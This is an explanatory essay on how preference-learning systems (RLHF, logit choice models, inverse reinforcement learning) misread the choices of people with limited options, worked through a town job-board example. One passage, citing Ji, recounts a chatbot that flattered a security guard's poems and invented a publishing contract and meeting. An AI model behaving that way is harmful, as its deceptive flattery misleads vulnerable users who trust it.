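# Learning preferences from people with limited options, and how it can entrench deprivation

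## How limited options end up as training data

A preference learner is a system that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings, spending or other behaviour, and then acts on the estimate. For example, a chatbot developer collects judgements about which of two answers is better, a video site counts clicks and minutes watched, a job board logs applications, and a city may hand out scarce places to whoever applies or bids. This method is most plausible when people had a real choice, but many lacked money, transport, childcare or information, or had stopped expecting much, so their behaviour reflects those limits as well as their tastes. A preference learner that cannot separate the two will record some of the limits as tastes, and may then keep giving people what they were already stuck with.

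Chatbots are the most familiar current example of systems trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preference data and use it to fit a reward model, which scores outputs roughly as the human judges would. Finally, they adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. Recommenders often work from thinner evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the common practice of giving users what their clicks suggest they want, and warns that the preferences behind those clicks may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (changed to fit what the person could get).

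These systems share an idea from economics called revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) credits the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1948. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the version for AI, in which "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer", and grants that it has attractions, since machines can observe behaviour and welfare economists have studied the approach at length. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985), from a pair of Cambridge lectures by the economist Amartya Sen, reports a milder and more careful version of the textbook claim, in which a person who picks x when y is also available gets more utility from x. The condition that y is available is easy to overlook, but someone who took x when y was out of reach has given no evidence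 about how much they value y.

### The logit rule

People are not perfectly consistent, so many preference learners use a softened form of revealed preference in which better options are likelier choices but not certain ones. The usual formula is the logit rule. Give every option a number for how much the person values it. Raise e (about 2.718) to that number. The probability that the person picks an option is its exponentiated value divided by the sum of the exponentiated values of everything in the option set:

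P(i | S) = exp(v(i)) / Σ exp(v(j)), summing over every j in S

Here S is the option set, meaning the alternatives that were open to the person and that they noticed. It can be much smaller than the full menu, which is everything that exists according to the analyst or system. A constrained choice is a choice from an option set smaller than the full menu.

Under this rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Dividing the probability of one option by the probability of another cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(v(i) − v(j)). The gap between two options' values is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares, and an analyst can calculate it from the shares alone. Only gaps can be recovered, because adding the same amount to every value changes no probability, so the analyst can set one option's value to zero by convention.

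*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes the rule's origin. Psychologists such as Duncan Luce treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden, an economist who shared the 2000 Nobel prize, instead assumed that each person picks whatever is best for them, and that their choices are uncertain only to the analyst, who sees only part of what makes an option best. If the unseen part follows a particular skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), independently for each option, the choice probabilities are given exactly by the logit formula. A scale factor multiplying the values controls how noisy choices look, and as it grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option.

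McFadden's setup also had the analyst record some of each person's attributes, such as age and income, along with the alternatives available to that person and the choice they made. A click log or payroll file typically includes the choice but seldom the alternatives.

### Three jobs

Suppose a town has three kinds of work, and everyone in it values bookkeeping at 2, cleaning at 1 and care work at 0. With all three open and the scale factor at 1, exponentiating these values gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, shows that about 67 percent of people choose bookkeeping, 24 percent cleaning and 9 percent care work.

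Suppose 80 percent of them cannot take a bookkeeping job, because no bus reaches the offices in time or because nobody can mind the children until six. Of this group, 73 percent choose cleaning and 27 percent choose care work. The other 20 percent choose among all three jobs as before. Across the whole town, bookkeeping's share is then a fifth of 67 percent, or about 13 percent. Cleaning's share is a fifth of 24 percent plus four-fifths of 73 percent, or about 63 percent, and care work's is about 23 percent.

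A learner built on the assumption that everyone had the full menu takes the log of the ratio of those shares. The log of 13.3 over 63.4 is −1.56, so it estimates that bookkeeping is 1.56 below cleaning, when it is actually 1 above. The table gives the same calculation for smaller numbers of excluded people.

| People who cannot take bookkeeping | Bookkeeping share | Cleaning share | Care work share | Estimated value of bookkeeping minus cleaning |
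|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% | +1.00 |
| 20 percent | 53% | 34% | 13% | +0.44 |
| 50 percent | 33% | 49% | 18% | −0.38 |
| 80 percent | 13% | 63% | 23% | −1.56 |

Once about 37 percent of people lack access to bookkeeping, it ranks below cleaning. At 80 percent, bookkeeping ranks last of the three, 0.56 below care work, although it has the highest value for everyone in town.

Several checks that an engineer might rely on would miss the problem. The gap between cleaning and care work is exactly right in every row because everyone has both options, so spot-checking that pair reveals no error. The wrong model also fits perfectly, since putting the estimated values back into the formula with the full menu gives 13, 63 and 23 percent. Data from ten times as many people would only make the estimate of −1.56 more precise. A standard test, which Hausman and McFadden published in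 1984, re-estimates the model on a subset of the options and looks for a systematic change in the estimates. Run on these three shares alone, it finds none, because the log of a share ratio is the same whether or not the third option stays in the data.

The error shows up when somebody acts on the estimate. If the town provides buses and childcare, the learner's forecast is that 13 percent of people will take bookkeeping, but 67 percent do. A planner who relied on the forecast might well have decided that the buses were not worth the money. An analyst who knew which people had every option could estimate the preference gap correctly from their choices alone, but the shares don't show who those people are.

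### Five failures that look alike

In the town, the learner treats a closed option as a disliked one. It can make the same mistake with an option that a person never noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is the only one she noticed. If a robot assumes she also considered a plain packet that was cheaper and held more peanuts, it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They then simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where an artificial human demonstrated the best route from one set and the robot assumed a different set. In the worst cases the robot's estimate was the opposite of the truth. But the median loss in performance was zero for every type of mismatch they tried, so the mistake often didn't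 change what the robot did. They drew most of the sets at random and concede that this is unrealistic. Real exclusion probably does more harm, because in the town the same option stays closed to the same people every day, and the errors all push in the same direction.

Low expectations can raise people's ratings without changing what they want. Two cleaners might do the same job for the same pay, with shifts that change at a day's notice. One came from a worse job and gives this one four stars out of five. The other had hoped for steadier hours and gives it two. A platform that averages stars would count the first cleaner as well served, though she may want steady hours just as much. Sen does not find it puzzling that people can learn to be satisfied without something they still value. To argue against using happiness as the sole measure of living standards, he uses the harsher example of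 someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content.

Money distorts the measure in a different way. Suppose the town sells places on a bookkeeping course to the highest bidders. One applicant has 30 a month to spare and bids all of it. Another has 900 to spare and bids 60 out of mild curiosity. The second bid wins, and a learner that treats bids as a measure of desire will rank the curious applicant as wanting the course more. Neither applicant misreported anything, and both could choose the course, at least on paper.

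A system's own outputs can also shrink the next round of options. Suppose people find work only through a job board, and the board lists just the two jobs with the highest estimated values. The board stops listing bookkeeping, the 20 percent who could have taken it no longer see it, and the next shares are 0, 73 and 27 percent. With no bookkeeping choices in the data, the logit estimate of its value has no lower limit. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the behaviour that becomes its next training data. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think some influence of this kind is unavoidable, because systems that structure interaction are never neutral. They want developers to govern how a system changes people's preferences over time, whereas most current work treats those preferences as a fixed target.

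### When the preference itself has changed

In all of these cases, the person may still want what the estimate undervalues. An adaptive preference, by contrast, has itself changed to fit what the person could get, so they no longer want what they were denied.

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them sour. Elster asks why utilitarians should judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if people tend to "adjust their aspirations to their possibilities". By the utilitarian standard, the fox loses nothing when somebody keeps him from the grapes, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour because he was convinced he would never get them, and Elster finds it hard to justify the allocation by a preference that the exclusion produced.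 On this account the change is not deliberate. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it as a non-conscious reaction to the discomfort of an unreachable desire, and as only one form of adaptation.

Sen, writing about poverty, distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. He says the "defeated and the downtrodden" lack the courage to desire what more fortunate people desire with easy confidence, and they come to terms with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". On his account, someone may not desire a thing because they lack hope and fear disappointment, yet value it as much as anyone. So Sen's underdog might still choose the grapes on what he calls "serious and fearless reflection", whereas Elster's fox no longer wants them.

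Gabriel applies the worry to AI, where a system that responds only to preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, care and risk. They also review psychological experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. These experiments are only indirect evidence of adaptation to deprivation, because they concern options people turned down rather than options they never had.

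Correcting for closed options does not correct for adaptation. Suppose that years without access have lowered the value of bookkeeping from 2 to −1 for the excluded 80 percent of the town. The observed shares are still 13, 63 and 23 percent, because the choices of people who cannot take a job don't show how much they want it. An analyst who corrects for the closed option by looking only at the 20 percent with a full menu will forecast that 67 percent of everyone will choose bookkeeping once the buses run, but only 9 percent of the newly connected do. From then on everybody has the full menu, as the learner assumes, and its estimate of −1 for this group is accurate. A better model of the option set would not change that estimate. Philosophers disagree about whether a planner should defer to that value.

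The analyst also cannot tell from the new choices whether these people adapted to losing access or never cared for bookkeeping, because the figure would be 9 percent either way. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as what the same people wanted before they lost access.

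## Choosing which preferences a system should learn

The town's job board has two correct forecasts for bookkeeping, 13 percent while most people can't take the jobs and 67 percent once they can. An analyst can use statistical methods to get from one figure to the other, but not to decide which one the board should act on. Somebody has to choose a target first, meaning the quantity the system is supposed to estimate.

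Gabriel compares six possible targets for AI, from literal instructions to moral values. For people with few options, four matter most:

- Present preferences: how someone ranks what is in front of them now, on the terms it comes with.
- Wider-menu preferences: what they would choose from a larger option set if their tastes stayed the same.
- Informed preferences: what they would want if they knew the facts and had tried the alternatives.
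- A standard that does not rest on preference, such as needs or capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do something, whether or not the person uses it.

Suppose a cleaner from the excluded 80 percent can't work a bookkeeper's hours because nobody can look after her children until six. In the first case, she still values bookkeeping at 2 and cleaning at 1. In the second, years without the chance to be a bookkeeper have lowered the value she places on bookkeeping to −1. The table shows what the board would do for her under each target.

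| Target | If she still wants bookkeeping | If the wish has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Show cleaning jobs | Show cleaning jobs |
| Wider-menu preferences | Look for bookkeeping jobs within school hours, and count her as demand for childcare | Show cleaning jobs |
| Informed preferences | Show bookkeeping jobs with their pay and entry requirements, and offer a trial | Offer the same facts and trial, in case she changes her mind |
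| Capabilities | Make bookkeeping reachable and visible, then leave the choice to her | The same |

### Taking her wants as they stand

Learning present preferences has practical advantages. The company can check its predictions against later clicks, and nobody has to guess at wishes that the cleaner hasn't expressed. She may also need work this week, in which case a cleaning shift that starts on Monday is more useful to her than a bookkeeping job she would have to refuse.

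Gabriel objects that behaviour gives reliable information only about the choices people face, and that people sometimes want things that harm them or restrict others. He adds that adaptive preferences are a poor guide to what people "really want or deserve", because those who hold them may mistakenly believe that they are entitled to no more. A record of the cleaner's job applications misrepresents what she wants if her wish has survived. If it has faded, the record reflects what she wants accurately, but the question of what she deserves remains.

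A defender of preferences has a fair answer about Monday's shift but a weaker one about the childcare budget. The defender can say that the cleaner is badly off because she can't get what she wants, so the preference view already explains what is wrong. And if she has come to prefer cleaning, a good cleaning job does her more good than a job she dislikes. But a town that only satisfies existing wishes has no reason to pay for opportunities that people have stopped wanting.

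The wider-menu target keeps her tastes fixed and changes only her circumstances. The town can test such an estimate by providing the childcare and counting who takes the jobs. But somebody must decide which options the imagined menu includes. If it also included a teaching job that everyone values at 3, the forecast for bookkeeping would fall from 67 percent to 24 percent, even though nobody's opinion of bookkeeping had changed. The target also does little for people whose wish has faded, because a planner could read their 9 percent take-up as proof that nobody had needed the buses.

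### What she would want if she knew more

Some preferences rest on mistaken beliefs that a system can correct. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting those theories changes the preferences. If the cleaner wrongly thinks that bookkeeping requires a degree, the board can tell her that it doesn't.

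Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution for cases like this, where wants change because people learn something. They think this fails when wants adapt to an oppressive environment, because nothing makes the later preferences more informed or more rational than the earlier ones. The same problem arises when circumstances improve. If the cleaner gets childcare and her old wish comes back, she hasn't necessarily learned anything new, so a system can't assume the revived wish is better informed.

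Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, recounts a related argument by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum about videos that the women's organisation SEWA made to make women more aware of their options. Nussbaum points out that nobody would have called it progress if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day. People approve of the change because they already believe self-respect and economic independence are good.

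Experience can also change what a person prefers. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on choices that change the person who makes them. After a year of bookkeeping the cleaner might love it, and after another year of cleaning she might be glad she stayed. A designer who wants to defer to her experienced preferences has to decide which experience counts. Informed preferences are therefore a workable target when she lacks a specific fact, but a much less certain one when forming them would take years of living differently.

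### Standards that do not come from preference

A standard based on needs could be quite bossy. If the board aimed only to raise her income, it would push her toward the best-paid job whether or not she wanted it. A standard based on capabilities leaves more of the choice to her. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's remark that people may or may not exercise these freedoms, because "the choice is theirs". In *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), London and Heidari apply the approach to AI products, which they think should help people advance their own life plans. Ji objects that people make many important decisions before they have a settled plan to advance.

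Gabriel sees much merit in a target based on people's interests. Views vary somewhat across time and place, but most people accept that health, nutrition, shelter and education are parts of a good life, and capability measures have won a degree of agreement across cultures. But he argues that interests alone don't settle how to make trade-offs between people, or whose interests count.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with the standards that fit its role rather than with people's preferences. A general assistant would be held to the standards of a good assistant, who doesn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another, admits that some options are hard to compare, and helps people make informed choices. They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate chatbot answers typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful,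 not whether they would personally enjoy it. A job board built this way would still learn which shifts the cleaner likes, but it would treat her applications as evidence about how to help her, not as the definition of help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standard, which may make it depend on people's preferences again. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aggregated preferences as a target but bases its own minimum standard on what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want.

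Nussbaum protects her list of central capabilities by discounting preferences that conflict with it. Begon sees a danger of circularity, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to draw up the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it. The philosopher Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account respects people in only one of the two ways it should. To avoid the circularity, Begon asks whether someone has had an opportunity, not whether they value it. On this test, a woman's rejection of economic independence is good evidence about its worth if she has had it, but not otherwise.

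### How far a system may change her

Kanwal and Tran ask how far a system may change a person's wants while serving them, a question that applies whichever target a designer picks. In their framework, a system tries to improve someone's well-being but may use only policies that meet five constraints. It should avoid setting the person's immediate wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse the result in hindsight. The system should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, and should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

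To limit how much a system shifts a person's preferences, the designer compares the system's policy with a baseline policy that represents how those preferences would otherwise have developed. At each step, the designer measures the gap between the preferences expected under the two policies. The sum of these gaps must not exceed a fixed limit.

Suppose the cleaner values bookkeeping at −1, and that seeing bookkeeping jobs on the board would raise this by 0.2 a month. Without the board it would stay at −1. The gap would be 0.2 after one month and 0.4 after two, and the monthly gaps would add up to 4.2 after six months and 5.6 after seven. With a budget of 5, the board would have to stop before the seventh month, even though she would value bookkeeping at 0.4 by then and still prefer cleaning. The budget is meant to stop manipulation, but here it would also protect the effects of her exclusion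 on what she prefers.

A different baseline gives the opposite result. If childcare had always been available, she might value bookkeeping at 2. Against that baseline, leaving her at −1 creates a gap of 3 every month, so doing nothing would exceed the budget in the second month. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. They leave open which baseline to use, how large the budget should be, and how to measure the gap, and they have not tested the framework in an experiment.

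### The charge of paternalism

If the cleaner says she wants cleaning work, a board that aims at anything else can be accused of paternalism, or overriding her wishes for her own good. Its operators know much less about her life than she does. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but they concede that such systems can contain hidden values and push users towards a narrow set of values.

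Stanford's course slides *Whose Preferences?* recommend respecting preferences by default. They allow a system to override preferences formed under bad conditions, such as fatigue or manipulation, as long as people get an explanation and can appeal. A designer who counted poverty as one of these conditions would override poor people's preferences far more often than rich people's.

The usual reply is that a designer can offer more options without changing anyone's values. The board can add bookkeeping jobs with school hours to the cleaner's results, state what they pay, and leave the cleaning jobs where they were. She can apply if she still wants bookkeeping, and otherwise she loses a few seconds scrolling past. Laukkonen and colleagues would go further and let people authorise a system to hold them to their longer-term goals. However, someone who has stopped hoping for better work may never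 ask for that, which is a reason to show more options by default.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give this idea a mathematical form. Their AI estimates each person's chance of attaining each of many possible goals, discounted for delay, and doesn't try to learn which goals the person wants. A person's power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared chances. Ignoring the discount, someone who can certainly get either of two jobs has 1 bit, and someone who can get any of three has 1.58. If an unreliable bus gives the cleaner only an even chance of holding a third job, that job adds 0.25 to the sum, and she has 1.17 bits.

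When it combines people, the formula gives extra weight to those with the least power. With its inequality setting at 1, opening a third job to someone who has two counts about twice as much as opening a fourth to someone who has three. Its main advantage is that it favours the excluded cleaner without any judgement about her wishes. Its drawback is that it treats all goals alike, so a new job that nobody in town would ever want scores as highly as bookkeeping. Heitzig and Potham leave testing the approach to a companion paper.

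Showing people more options helps only if the options are real. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, working twelve-hour shifts, whose chatbot praised his poems and promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance. It gave him a place to meet the agent, but nobody came. Ji argues that people with few trusted advisers and little room for error have the most to lose from such guidance. A job board that shows the cleaner a bookkeeping job she can't reach could do her similar but milder harm.

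### Goods that cannot wait

Sometimes there isn't time to give people more options before deciding. Suppose the town has ten childcare places for September and forty families who could use them. Another nursery couldn't open by then, so whoever runs the list has to rank the families now. If they rank by how strongly people ask, they are relying on present preferences again, and the cleaner whose wish has faded may not apply at all.

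Begon discusses an example of Sen's that shows how far such a ranking can go wrong. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5 percent of widowers in India described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although the widows suffered more malnutrition. If a clinic served equal numbers of both and drew lots among those who described their health this way, about 5 of every 100 appointments would go to widows.

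The clinic can put the widows first without calling them irrational. Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's own interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what they are owed. A widow who feeds her children before herself may be acting sensibly, since she cares about them and they may look after her later. But her contentment is no reason to give her less healthcare than a man who complains more. The clinic can hold an appointment for her and give it to someone else if she declines, so it doesn't have to force treatment on anyone.

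The argument covers only things that people are entitled to. Begon notes that the fox in the fable might be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him grapes. A bookkeeping job is arguably more like the grapes than like healthcare, while childcare that allows a parent to work a normal day is more plausibly something the town owes. If so, the cleaner's faded wish for bookkeeping gives the town no reason to steer her into it or to move her down the childcare list.

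People still disagree about whose views should shape the list of entitlements. Begon would set aside a person's rejection of an opportunity they never had, which leaves the most deprived people with the least influence on that item. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. The two ideas are compatible if the town treats whether to offer a place and how to provide it as separate questions. The cleaner is probably the best source on which hours and locations would work for her, even if her remark that she can manage without a place is weak evidence about whether she should be offered one.

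## Inferring what people want from behaviour when their options were limited

Suppose the town chooses the wider-menu target, so its job board has to estimate what the cleaner would pick if bookkeeping were open to her. The board has only a log of the shifts she worked. The usual machine-learning method for inferring a person's goals from such a log is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the machine searches for behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

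Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to Ng and Russell (2000). The largest published use they know of is on Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The method suits driving well because the road map shows which routes each driver could have taken, but there is no comparable record of which of the town's jobs each person could have taken.

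### From behaviour to belief

The learner begins with a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. It then works out how likely the person's behaviour would have been under each one. Most versions assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they follow the logit rule, applied to whole courses of action with their later consequences. Finally, the learner multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a choice c from an option set C:

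P(R | c, C) ∝ P(R) × exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′)), summing over every c′ in C

Here R(c) is the total reward of c under the reward function R, β is the scale factor for consistency, and ∝ means "proportional to". The option set C, which the analyst has to supply, appears only in the sum, but it determines what the choice is evidence of, because choosing c supports reward functions under which c scores well compared with the other options in C.

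Suppose the board initially considers it equally likely that the cleaner prefers bookkeeping by 1 or cleaning by 1. With β at 1 and both jobs open, she would clean on 27 percent of days in the first case and 73 percent in the second. Each day of cleaning multiplies the odds that she prefers cleaning by 2.72, and five days multiply them by 148. If only cleaning was open, she would clean every day whichever job she preferred, so the odds stay the same. The table shows the probability the board assigns to her preferring cleaning, including when the board starts with even odds on whether bookkeeping is open.

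| Days of cleaning in the log | Board assumes both jobs were open | Board knows only cleaning was open | Board starts with even odds that bookkeeping is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 58% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50% | 51% |

If she wants bookkeeping and can't get it, more data only increases the first board's confidence in the wrong answer. The uncertain board does much better. Someone with a mild taste for cleaning would have done some bookkeeping by now if she could, so an unbroken run of cleaning suggests that bookkeeping is closed to her. The probability the board assigns to this rises from 50 percent to 90 after five days and 98 after ten, but only because the engineer ruled out any taste for cleaning stronger than 1.

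### Which wrong option sets do the most harm

Freedman and colleagues also used their grid-world simulations to compare different kinds of error a robot can make about a human's option set. Each of the four grids had 20 by 20 squares, with a start in one corner, a goal in the opposite corner and lava in between. The simulated human's reward depended on lava, the goal and time. The robot updated its beliefs once with the human's real option set and once with a wrong one, then planned a route from each set of beliefs. Regret is the true reward of the route planned using the real set minus that of the route planned using the wrong set. It is negative when the wrong set happened to lead to the better route.

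The errors fall into five classes, based on whether the human's own set contained the best option and how the robot's set differed from hers. Each class had 24 trials.

| Was the best option open to the human? | Set the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | about 0 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

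A few cases with very high regret, the largest 24.7, account for the figure of 2.06. Such cases can happen when the human's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list includes that route and some shorter ones with less lava, but leaves out the other bad one. Her route is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long journeys. The board in the town would make the same mistake if the cleaner could choose between cleaning and care work, but the board thought she was choosing between cleaning and bookkeeping. If its list had all three jobs, the board could at least see that she turned down care work.

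Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. The theorem requires that the person would make the same choice from the real set of options as from the assumed one, and that errors are equally likely in either direction. Swapping the two sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the table has both 0.04 and −0.04. The town meets neither condition, because most people who now clean would choose bookkeeping from the full menu, and a board that treats its own listings as everyone's option set always errs in the same direction.

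### Whether to assume a large option set

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set of options, since that makes the worst class of error less likely. This works well for people who could get their best option. Suppose someone likes bookkeeping more than care work or cleaning, and chose it when the only alternative was care work. If the board wrongly thinks that cleaning was also open to her, it will correctly conclude that she prefers bookkeeping to cleaning.

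For deprived people the best option is often the one that is missing, so the bottom two rows of the table apply. Assuming too large a set of options still does much less harm there than assuming one that only partly overlaps with the real set. However, this holds only if the person had at least two options, so that the robot's list includes something she turned down. The cleaner with one job open turned nothing down, and a board that adds bookkeeping to her list assigns 99 percent probability to the opposite of the truth. The advice is therefore least reliable for the people with the fewest options.

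Even one extra option can do harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated human considered only routes that end at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. The resulting regret was 0.67, about three times the average for sets that were too large and included a best option the human lacked.

An assumed set of options that is too small is also easier to notice than one that is too large. If the board assumes that bookkeeping is closed and the cleaner then works a bookkeeping shift, her shift shows that the assumption is false. Freedman and colleagues would have a robot in this position fall back on a safe default. But if the board wrongly assumes that bookkeeping is open, no shift she works can reveal the mistake.

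When the board suspects that someone had few options, it is safer to compare only the jobs that were certainly open to them. Since the logit odds between two jobs don't depend on the rest of the menu, the board can still learn how the cleaner ranks cleaning against care work. But it learns nothing about bookkeeping, and it discards good evidence if that job was open to her all along. If the board's belief stays at 50 percent, the town can at least see that her preference is unknown. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its option set with the person, so the board could ask her whether she can get to an office by nine.

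### Inferring the constraints instead

Another approach is to infer which options people lacked. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for constraints, meaning rules or barriers, that would explain why people passed up something more rewarding. Scobee and Sastry (2019) gave an early version in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on simulated behaviour and recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

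The method keeps the noisy-rational formula but gives zero probability to any course of action that breaks a constraint. Forbidding something that nobody did shifts its probability onto what people did do, which makes the data more likely. At each step, the algorithm forbids whatever improves the fit most. A penalty on the number of constraints stops it from forbidding everything that nobody happened to do.

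Suppose the engineer specifies that the cleaner prefers bookkeeping by 1. She would then have a 0.14 percent chance of cleaning on all five days if bookkeeping were open, and would be certain to do so if it were closed. After those five days, the board's probability that bookkeeping is closed rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. If the engineer instead specifies that she prefers cleaning by 1, the same five days raise it only to 83 percent. So the board can learn about her options only if it is first given her preferences.

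*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers assume the reward is known because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot whose task is to reach a shelf, but the board in the town can't assume it knows the cleaner's tastes, because it is trying to find them out.

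Engineers also designed these methods for constraints that a machine ought to obey, such as safe distances between cars. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the real one. The constraint is stricter when there are fewer demonstrations. That caution is sensible for a self-driving car, but the town needs an estimate of the barrier to remove it. A job board that obeyed such a constraint would stop listing office jobs for the cleaner, and would rule out more jobs the less it knew about her.

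The inferred constraint may not be the barrier the person faced. The title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) uses a control theory term for the states from which a failure can no longer be avoided. A careful driver stays away from the wall, and also from any speed and position that would make hitting it inevitable. Likewise, the cleaner's real constraint may be that she has to collect her children by six. A learner would see her avoid every job from which she couldn't get back in time, and might record all of those jobs as closed to her. If the bus became faster, that list would be wrong even though her deadline hadn't changed.

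### Why a closed job looks like a hated one

Liu and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with two paths. The short one earns 10 and the long one earns 9, yet the expert always takes the long one. The short path may run through a spot the expert is forbidden to enter, or the expert may only dislike that spot, enough to lower the short path's value by, say, 1.5, to 8.5. Both explanations fit the expert's choices. If the long path's reward fell to 8, an expert who only dislikes the spot would switch to the short path, while one who is forbidden to enter it would keep taking the long one.

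The same ambiguity affects the board that started with even odds on whether bookkeeping was open. It decided the job was closed because it had considered only mild preferences. If it also allows that she might prefer cleaning by 10, she would clean five days in a row with 99.98 percent probability even if bookkeeping were open. After a thousand days of cleaning, the evidence would still favour the job being closed over her hating it by only 5 percent. A pay cut for cleaners could separate the two explanations, as the worse path does in the example, but only if it outweighed her dislike of bookkeeping.

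Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. So the cleaner's log fits a woman who likes cleaning and acts sensibly, a woman who has no preference and cleans out of habit, and a woman who hates cleaning and reliably does what she likes least.

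Preferring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour does not settle what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner (how a person chooses) and the reward (what they want). Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, since "she wants whatever she does" takes hardly any code beyond the behaviour itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one that fits the same behaviour and is about as short, but has the opposite wants. The measure depends on the programming language, so they call these results semi-formal, though they think any reasonable language would give them.

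The researchers conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which it can't get from observation alone. They expect people to supply similar assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Almost nobody, for example, would believe that the cleaner reliably picks what she hates. The researchers also accept that current methods work well on many well-specified problems.

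Their theorem concerns faulty planning rather than closed options, but either can mean that she never chooses bookkeeping, however much she wants it. Closed options are an easier problem in practice, because somebody can check whether a bus runs or a nursery has places, whereas no such record could show how rational she is.

### Learning tastes and constraints together

Liu and colleagues describe learning the reward and the constraint together as relatively unexplored, and the methods they review need further assumptions. To get a single answer, one method assumes that both are weighted sums of known features. In another, a designer picks the features that define the task, and the method attributes any behaviour those features can't explain to the constraint. If the designer listed only pay and hours, the method would treat the missing bus as a constraint, but it would also treat a dislike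 of spreadsheets as one, even though that is a preference.

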